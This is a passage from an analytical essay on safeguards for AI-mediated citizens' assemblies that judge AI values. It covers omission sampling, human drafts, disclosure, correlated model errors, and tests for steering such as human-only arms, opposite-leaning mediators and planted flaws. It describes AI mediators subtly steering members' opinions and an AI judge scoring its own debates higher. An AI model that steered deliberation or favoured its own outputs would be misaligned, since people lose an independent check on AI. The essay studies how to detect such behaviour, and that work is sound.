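McKinney suggests moving groups between human and AI facilitators, which would limit how long any one facilitator could influence a group. This would only halve the AI's role, and a group might carry an idea from its AI session into its human one.

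### Checking a summary for what it left out

Linking every claim in a summary to the contributions behind it lets a reader catch claims that no participant made. It doesn't help her find a view that the summary omits, because there is no claim to click on. Organisers could also list every contribution that no claim cites, but a model might still cite a contribution while ignoring its main point.

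A person can look for omissions by reading a random sample of the originals. Suppose 30 of 1,000 people raised the same objection, and a reviewer reads 100 contributions. The probability that she sees the objection at least once is about:

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95

At 50 words each, 100 contributions would come to 5,000 words, which she could read in less than half an hour. She should list the main views before she opens the AI's summary, so that it doesn't influence what she looks for. The method is poor at finding rare experiences. If only one person in the 1,000 had nursed a dying parent, there would be just a 10 per cent chance that she would read that person's contribution.

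Members should also be able to correct the summary. Kelly McBride, who helped lead Scotland's Climate Assembly, told McKinney that human staff can sort contributions on a whiteboard while members watch. A language model's sorting is much harder to follow. McKinney therefore recommends showing members the result so they can comment on it.

The timing of an AI summary matters. Facilitators told Chwalisz and colleagues that participants lose energy when AI takes over making sense of a discussion. Tired members given a finished summary may approve it just to move on. If each table first writes its own three main points, members have something to compare with the AI's version. Chwalisz and colleagues recommend treating an AI summary as a first draft for the group to revise, but this is advice from practice rather than an experimental finding.

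### Drafts, dissent and the final vote

The OECD warns that AI may oversimplify a debate when drafting positions, and propose "central options" that don't reflect the debate's complexity. Members can't choose a position that no draft contains, so people should write at least some of the drafts. On whether AI should discuss assisted dying, supporters of refusal and supporters of free discussion could each write one draft, and the drafting AI could write two. Members could then rank all four, along with "none of these", without knowing who wrote which.

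Tessler and colleagues showed that groups can choose between human and machine statements, but they didn't test whether adding human drafts reduces steering. Hiding who wrote each draft keeps members from trusting the AI's draft just because they think machines are objective, but they could still choose it because it is better written. A length limit would help a little. It might be better to vote first on the rule itself (whether to refuse, answer when asked or discuss freely) and then on the wording.

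Members also need the right to amend a draft or send it back. The evidence for this safeguard is better, because people in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred statements that used their critiques. But those critiques went to the same model that had written the first draft. McBride asks at what point the AI becomes a participant, and a model that interprets every objection to its own text is close to being one. Members should be able to ask a person to revise the draft instead.

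If some members still disagree, they should write their own minority report, and the organisers should publish it unedited beside the main one. This prevents a mediator from reducing their reasons to a brief, polite mention. It works only if the dissenters can find one another. Ten people who each feel alone at their table may never learn that a tenth of the assembly agrees with them. Organisers could use the first opinion forms to identify dissenters and, with their consent, put them in touch. A slate of statements could also represent their views, but the AI would still choose the wording.

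Before the final vote, members should discuss the draft without AI, with the original contributions available, so they can compare memories and notice what the draft got wrong. This may not reverse changes in their opinions, since people in the autocomplete experiments still favoured the assistant's side after they had stopped using it. Members may also be out of practice at working without AI. Chwalisz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading made people perform worse once the help was gone. Members who have relied on AI summaries for three weekends could have similar trouble with the original contributions, so it would be better to include some sessions without AI from the start. No experiment seems to have tested whether discussion without AI before the vote reduces steering.

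The result can still be distorted at the last stage, when it is presented to the public. McKinney reports a suggestion that AI could write versions of the recommendations for different audiences, for instance by age or political leaning. That could get more people to read them, but conservatives and liberals might receive different accounts of what the assembly decided. Every version should at least link to the text that members approved.

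### Independent operators and outside audits

An assembly judging a company's AI should have an organiser that the company doesn't control. But an independent organiser may still rent the company's model, as DemocracyNext's use of Claude shows. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that deliberation could come to depend on a few providers, and mention publicly funded models such as Spain's ALIA as an alternative.

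They accept that public models might give poorer results at first. That may be acceptable for an independent check on AI values, because a weaker model's random omissions threaten independence less than a stronger model's errors would if those errors all favoured its developer's values.

To check what happened at an assembly, auditors need the original contributions, the logs and access to the same version of the model, not just a description of the software. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register, which the OECD recommends as an example, lists the algorithms the government uses and how citizens can object to a decision. A similar entry for an assembly could show that a model had summarised the discussion, but not what it had left out. Under a blueprint from the civil-society organisation ECNL, organisers would go further by recording how severe and how likely the harm to each affected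 group would be, and by consulting those groups. Both steps help before an assembly starts, but they don't record what happened during it.

Auditors have the easiest access when the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because they can then run the model again years later. A company may withdraw a closed model within months. The OECD cautions that calling an AI system "open source" can be misleading, since the code may be public when the training data is not. An auditor with only the weights could show that a model leans towards refusal, but might never find out why.

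### Why disclosure is not enough

Almost all the official guidance recommends telling people when AI is involved. People have a right to know, and without disclosure they can't ask for changes. But knowing about a bias doesn't seem to remove its effect, as the failed disclaimers showed. Enríquez and colleagues point out that a system can be fully transparent about how it works and still manipulate people. Disclosure protects a member only if she can also act on it, for example by asking for a human summary.

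Disclosure could also change who takes part. Sharoff describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The study did not show them any actual AI output, so they might have reacted differently after trying it. But the risk is serious for an assembly on AI values. Suppose 40 per cent of the public are sceptics, and they accept invitations half as often as everyone else:

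sceptics' share of the assembly = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.25

If people sceptical of AI decline to join an assembly that uses it, the assembly would be friendlier to AI than the public from the start. Hiding the AI would be dishonest, and people would be right to distrust the result when they found out. Organisers can instead recruit by attitude to AI as well as by age and education, and offer some tables with no AI, though some sceptics would still stay away.

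### Why several models may fail together

Using models from several developers could let one company's model catch another's errors. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different errors.

Return to the example in which a cautious model fails to draft the compromise on assisted dying at 50 tables in 100. If three models each missed it at half the tables, independently of one another, all three would miss it at only 12 or 13. Now suppose that they share a blind spot. At 40 tables all three miss the compromise for the same reason, and at each of the other 60 every model has an independent one-in-six chance of missing it. Each model alone still fails at 50 tables, but the number at which all three fail is:

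40 + 60 × (1/6)³ ≈ 40.3

Adding two more models recovers the missed compromise at fewer than ten tables. Adding one human drafter instead would recover it at 25, even if the drafter also misses the compromise half the time, as long as the drafter's mistakes are unrelated to the models'.

These numbers are invented, but both IssueBench and the editing experiment found that models from different companies lean in similar directions. Enríquez and colleagues note that people tend to treat related sources as independent, which makes them overconfident. An assembly that sees three models agree might therefore trust a shared mistake more than if only one model had made it.

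Comparing summaries from several models can still reveal the quirks of one. If two summaries mention an objection and the third doesn't, someone should check the originals. If all three agree, the organisers have learned little about any leaning the models might share, so a person still needs to read the sample.

### What the human steps cost

Each of these checks takes some of the time that AI is meant to save, but using AI to summarise can still save time even with substantial checking. In Cambridge, England, a tool for analysing a planning consultation cut the time needed to process written responses by about half, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung. If human checks took a fifth of the original time, the city would still save about 30 per cent.

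Chwalisz and colleagues rank uses of automation by how much they weaken members' own skills. They consider transcription, translation and scheduling almost harmless. Having AI write the first summary deprives members of some practice but may be worth it, while handing over facilitation or the work of making sense of a discussion defeats the assembly's purpose. A check on AI values needs a slightly different ranking, with translation treated as riskier, because often nobody else at the table can tell that the model has softened a sentence.

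Some safeguards also cost no more as the number of participants grows. A random sample of 100 contributions is about as likely to reveal a view held by 3 per cent of people in a group of 10,000 as in a group of 1,000, so a reviewer doesn't need to read more for the larger group. Writing a human draft takes no longer when more people will vote on it. An organiser who needs to save money should therefore give up these safeguards last.

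Human facilitation is much more expensive. McKinney cites a process on Stanford's platform with 2,069 small groups, which would have needed more than 500 human moderators working in 19 languages. A final weekend without AI requires about a dozen facilitators for an assembly of 100 people and at least 1,250 for an assembly of 10,000. Organisers who could find that many would have much less reason to use AI.

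## How can one test whether the check could contradict the AI?

An assembly's approval of an AI's values is informative only if the assembly would probably have rejected worse ones. Suppose a value document is as likely to be bad as good, and an assembly approves 95 per cent of good documents and a share *f* of bad ones. By Bayes' rule:

P(document is good, given approval) = 0.95 / (0.95 + *f*)

Approval raises the probability that the document is good from 50 per cent to 51 per cent if *f* is 0.90, and to 76 per cent if *f* is 0.30. If the assembly approves every document, its approval leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

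Repeating a weak check doesn't help much. Ten independent approvals with *f* at 0.90 would raise the probability to 63 per cent, which is still less than a single approval from the stricter assembly would give. Ten assemblies that share an AI mediator wouldn't be independent.

*f* also depends on which AI assists the forum. In an invented example from earlier, a forum approved a mistaken rule 20 per cent of the time with a neutral model and 50 per cent of the time with a model that favoured it. Organisers who measured *f* with the neutral model would think an approved rule had an 83 per cent chance of being good, but the chance would be 66 per cent if the forum's AI favoured the mistaken rule. So they have to test the process with an AI that makes the kind of mistake they are worried about.

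### Recording the AI's answers beforehand

Before the members meet, organisers can ask the model under review the assembly's questions many times, in several wordings, and do the same with the mediator if it is a different model. They should give the answers to an outside body so that nobody can change them later. After the assembly votes, they count the questions on which members decided against the model's answer.

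The most useful questions for this test are those on which members disagreed with the model at the start. If there were six such questions and members ended up agreeing with the model on all of them, the process would fail the test. There would be a 1 in 64 chance of this happening if members were as likely to switch as to stay on each question. But the model may have had the better answers, in which case members were right to switch.

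*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's answers can depend heavily on its instructions. The researchers put eight policy questions from South Korean national surveys to OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Without a persona, the model was unanimous or nearly so on six of them, whereas the public never split more unevenly than 70 to 30. On three questions, the model clearly favoured the less popular position, so an assembly could have contradicted it. But when the researchers told it to answer as various Korean citizens, its support for putting climate adaptation before renewable energy rose from 1 to 97 per cent. Organisers therefore need to record the model's answers under the same instructions it will run on.

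The same paper contains the closest comparison yet between a real deliberative verdict and model output on the same question. In 2017, a deliberative poll in South Korea considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at the start and 59.2 per cent at the end. Jang and colleagues used the survey records of 498 real respondents to create simulated citizens, and had six recent models play them in debates. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction, with support for resuming ranging from 31 to 49 per cent.

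A human panel can evidently reach a different conclusion from six models, at least when it deliberates without them and before anybody has used a chatbot. But the models were playing citizens rather than giving their own answers. All six could also state the real result correctly when asked directly. This doesn't explain the mismatch, because giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the real panel. In another case, though, a model could repeat a published verdict, so organisers should record its answers before the verdict is published.

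Comparing the assembly's conclusions with the developer's value document is easier than recording the model's answers, and the constitution Anthropic drew from public input did differ from the company's own on about half of its concepts. But a model doesn't always follow its document, so the comparison can't replace recording the answers.

### Running the same deliberation without AI

Comparing AI-assisted groups with human-only groups helps to show whether members changed their minds because of the AI. Organisers assign groups at random to deliberate with or without it, and give every group the same briefing, questions and time. The process fails if the AI-assisted groups end up closer to the model's recorded answers than the human-only groups do, by more than a margin set in advance. To pass, the whole confidence interval for this difference has to fall below the margin. A result that isn't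 statistically significant is not enough.

Li and colleagues came close to this design in their study of a chatbot that prepares people for discussion, which had two human-only arms of about 130 groups each. They also asked participants whether they had used a search engine or another AI during the study. That question is worth copying, because an arm is no longer human-only if its members consult an AI on their own. However, participants used the chatbot only before their groups began to talk, so the experiment can't show what an AI does during a discussion or when drafting the group's conclusions.

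Human-only groups may also differ from AI-assisted ones for reasons unrelated to the AI's values. A human facilitator has leanings too, and a group that reads clearer summaries may learn more. A difference is therefore more worrying if the AI-assisted groups are closer to the model's recorded answers than if they differ in no particular direction.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) made a similar comparison across separate studies. In it, 4,088 Americans either discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models or chatted with one about travel. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, and about half of them concerned how chatbots should behave. Conversations about the proposals tended to shift average opinion in the same directions as the polls had, while conversations about travel did not.

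This is some reassurance that talking to an AI doesn't generally change people's opinions in ways that human deliberation would not. But the AI conversations didn't bring opinions closer together, as the polls had. The spread of opinion fell by 0.13 points on an 11-point scale in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues also didn't compare the shifts with the models' own answers to the 65 proposals, which would have been easy to collect and would have shown whether people were moving towards the models' opinions.

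Simulated citizens can't replace the human-only arm. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave five models the profiles of participants in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 voters. The real participants became 0.21 points less hostile to the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 10. After reading the briefing, GPT-5.1's simulated voters became 0.50 points more hostile. The voters simulated by Gemini, Claude and Llama softened five to seven times as much as the real ones, and DeepSeek's barely changed. The comparison is a little unfair, since the real voters also talked to one another and the simulated ones only read. Even so, an organiser who used AI to estimate what people would have decided without it would get different estimates from different models.

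### Giving groups mediators with opposite leanings

A more direct way to detect steering is to change only the mediator's leaning. Organisers could train or instruct one copy of a model to favour refusing to discuss assisted dying and another to favour discussing it freely. They would then assign the copies to groups at random, without telling members or facilitators which copy a group had. The process fails if the groups' verdicts differ in the direction of the leanings by more than the agreed margin. This difference will usually be larger than *D*, which compares a leaning model with one that does not lean, so organisers would need to add a neutral copy to measure *D*.

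Mediators from two different companies wouldn't be a substitute for the two copies, because Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, influenced people's opinions. To check that the copies have the intended leanings, organisers should have both write group statements from the same old contributions, and ask people to place the results on a scale from refusal to free discussion. If the two sets of statements look alike, the copies don't have those leanings, and similar verdicts would prove nothing. Asking the models for their opinions can't replace this check, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that stated opinions only loosely predict the slant a model adds when it edits.

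The main difficulty is making the artificial leaning resemble a natural one. Members might notice a crude slant and resist it, which would make the process look safer than it is. A slant much stronger than any that ordinary training produces could make the process look less safe than it is. Testing slants of several strengths would help with both problems. A pass would apply only to the leaning that organisers varied, because the comparison would not reveal any blind spot the two copies share.

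This test involves misleading people about the tool they are using, so organisers should run it as a research study, explain the deception fully afterwards, and never use it in an assembly whose verdict anyone will act on.

### Planting a flaw in the value document

Organisers can estimate *f* directly by giving panels a document known to be bad. They could take a real value document and add a rule that almost anyone would call a mistake once they noticed it, such as one requiring the assistant to tell anyone who asks about assisted dying that it is illegal everywhere. Other panels should receive the original document, so that a panel can't pass by objecting to everything. The process fails if panels approve the flawed version about as often as the original.

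A rough estimate doesn't need many panels. If panels missed the flaw 30 per cent of the time, the chance that nine panels in a row would catch it is:

0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04

Nine catches out of nine would therefore be good evidence that *f* is below 0.30 for flaws of this kind. The panels could be much smaller than an assembly.

The AI must share the flaw. An ordinary model would probably point out that the rule is false, and the panel might then reject the rule with the AI's help. That would show that the AI is useful, but not that members could contradict it. Organisers should therefore train or instruct the mediator to follow the flawed document.

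The organisers should also find out at which stage an objection gets lost. Suppose 30 of 100 members criticise the rule in private notes, but the AI's summary doesn't mention it and the assembly approves the document. The organisers then know to fix the summary. If nobody criticised the rule in the notes, a better summary won't help, and the cause is more likely to be the briefing or the members' own assumptions.

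Planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones, and people who suspect a test read more carefully. The method also works only where nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. A panel that catches a false statement about the law might still miss a more realistic error, such as a rule that is slightly too cautious.

None of these studies included all four tests. Li and colleagues used human-only arms, and Jang and colleagues compared a human verdict with simulated ones, but neither team gave groups mediators with opposite leanings or planted a flaw.

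### How many people a comparison needs

Cost is one obstacle to running the comparisons between arms. In the charity experiment described in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, the largest shift was 5.5 percentage points, so organisers might reasonably want to detect a shift of five points on a 100-point scale. Assume that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. Five people who deliberated together also provide less information than five strangers. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this, and a value of 0.1 means that a tenth of the variation in opinion lies between groups. With groups of *m* people, each arm needs:

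*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25/5)² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 from an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift. For groups of five, *n* is 392 × 1.4, or about 550 people in 110 groups per arm. Two arms need about 1,100 people, as many as 11 assemblies of 100.

Smaller experiments can detect only very large effects. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), 96 Koreans made business decisions in groups of three senior members and one junior. Some groups had no AI, some had an AI that argued against the emerging majority, and some had one that relayed the junior member's views. The seniors got their way in 80 per cent of decisions, and the paper concludes that neither kind of AI was enough to change the outcome. But the 24 groups were split across three conditions,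 so each condition had only about eight. The table shows what experiments of different sizes could detect, under the assumptions above.

| Experiment | People per arm | Smallest shift it would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Eight groups of four in each arm | 32 | 20 points |
| One assembly of 100, split in two | 50 | 17 points |
| 110 groups of five in each arm | 550 | 5 points |
| 686 groups of five in each arm | 3,430 | 2 points |

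These figures are too low for a real assembly, where members change tables and all read the same AI summary, so the whole assembly behaves like one large group. With *m* at 100 and ρ at 0.1, each arm would need about 43 assemblies. If ρ were only 0.02, each arm would need 12. Organisers will therefore have to run most tests in small online groups and assume that the results carry over to full assemblies.

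Organisers could reduce the number of people needed by adjusting for members' first opinions. If those correlate with final opinions at 0.7, the adjustment cuts the requirement roughly in half, to about 280 people per arm. Organisers could also copy the charity experiment, in which each group worked under every condition in turn and so served as its own comparison. Each group would judge a different rule under each condition, because it can't judge the same rule afresh.

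### Members who arrive already influenced

Participants' earlier use of chatbots weakens all four tests, in different ways.

| Test | What happens if members already lean towards the AI's position |
|---|---|
| Recording the AI's answers | Members and model agree from the start, so few disagreements remain to test |
| Human-only arm | Both arms start closer to the AI, and the comparison doesn't show it |
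| Opposite leanings | Both arms start closer to the AI, with less room to move further |
| Planted flaw | Members may share the assumption behind the flaw and see nothing wrong |

Suppose people who had never used a chatbot would put their support for a cautious rule at 50 out of 100, but earlier chatbot use has raised members' support to 60 before deliberation begins. The human-only groups stay at 60 and the AI-assisted groups end at 65. The experiment would correctly measure the mediator's effect as five points, but AI would have raised support in the assisted groups by 15 points in total. If developers also train models on what the public says, the public and the models may have been influencing each other for years.

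Organisers could recruit people who rarely use AI and compare their verdict with that of frequent users. A difference might reflect AI's earlier influence on the frequent users. But the two groups probably also differ in age, education, income and attitudes to technology, and organisers can adjust only for what they measure. Even people who avoid chatbots may read news or messages that others wrote with AI. People who rarely use AI may also be hard to find. If one adult in ten qualified, organisers would have to screen at least 11,000 people to fill two arms of 550.

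A cleaner experiment would be to pay a randomly chosen half of the recruits to avoid chatbots for a month before the assembly, since the two halves should otherwise be alike. This would show the effect of recent use, but a month's break can't undo the effects of several years of use.

Deliberative polls from before 2022 offer another comparison, because their participants had not used today's chatbots. However, Hewitt and colleagues warn that old polls may become invalid as information and attitudes change, especially on subjects like AI. For the rule on assisted dying, older surveys about what doctors should tell patients might give a rough baseline.

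At a minimum, organisers should ask members how much they use AI, as Hewitt and colleagues did before their conversations began. If heavier users hold opinions closer to the model's recorded answers, the AI may have influenced them, though people may also use a chatbot more when they like its answers.

### When an AI judges the deliberation

Someone also has to assess whether the groups deliberated well, and two arms of 110 groups produce many transcripts. Researchers increasingly use a language model for this, which can make the check depend on AI again even if no AI took part in the discussions. Suppose the model is biased towards caution and rates arguments for refusing to discuss assisted dying as better reasoned. Organisers who use its scores to choose between two ways of running an assembly will tend to keep the one that produces cautious verdicts.

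A model may also favour its own work. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-6-sol scored the reasoning in its own simulated debates 2.75 out of 3, while other judges scored it 1.95, so they used judges from Anthropic and Google instead. This removes the self-preference but not any leaning that models from different companies share.

High scores may not even show that participants listened to one another. In the debates that Jang and colleagues simulated, groups in which nobody changed sides scored as well for reasoning as groups in which many did (1.98 against 1.94), and much better for respect (1.95 against 1.25 out of 2). Simulated citizens who never saw what others had said scored at least as well on both measures as those who debated. Real people might produce different results, but a panel that politely approves whatever it receives could plausibly score highly.

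Human ratings can validate an AI judge, but only if they test the comparison that the judge will be used for. Li and colleagues used the same model as chatbot and judge, and had people check only individual messages. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports that off-the-shelf judges' correlations with people never exceeded 0.4, while a specially trained judge ranked five summarising models much as people did. For representativeness, the trained judge's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.60, but with only five models, chance would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in six.

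For a check on AI values, the judge's errors must also not depend on which side wins. If *J* is the judge's score for a discussion and *H* is the score that people give it, organisers can calculate:

*B* = average of (*J* − *H*) where the group sided with the AI − average of (*J* − *H*) where it did not

A judge's scores can correlate well with people's scores overall and still have a positive *B*, meaning the judge overrates discussions that end in agreement with the AI. Detecting a *B* of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 discussions on each side. The human raters should work without AI and without knowing which groups used it. Organisers should also ask the raters about their own chatbot use, because raters who share the judge's leaning would make *B* look smaller than it is.
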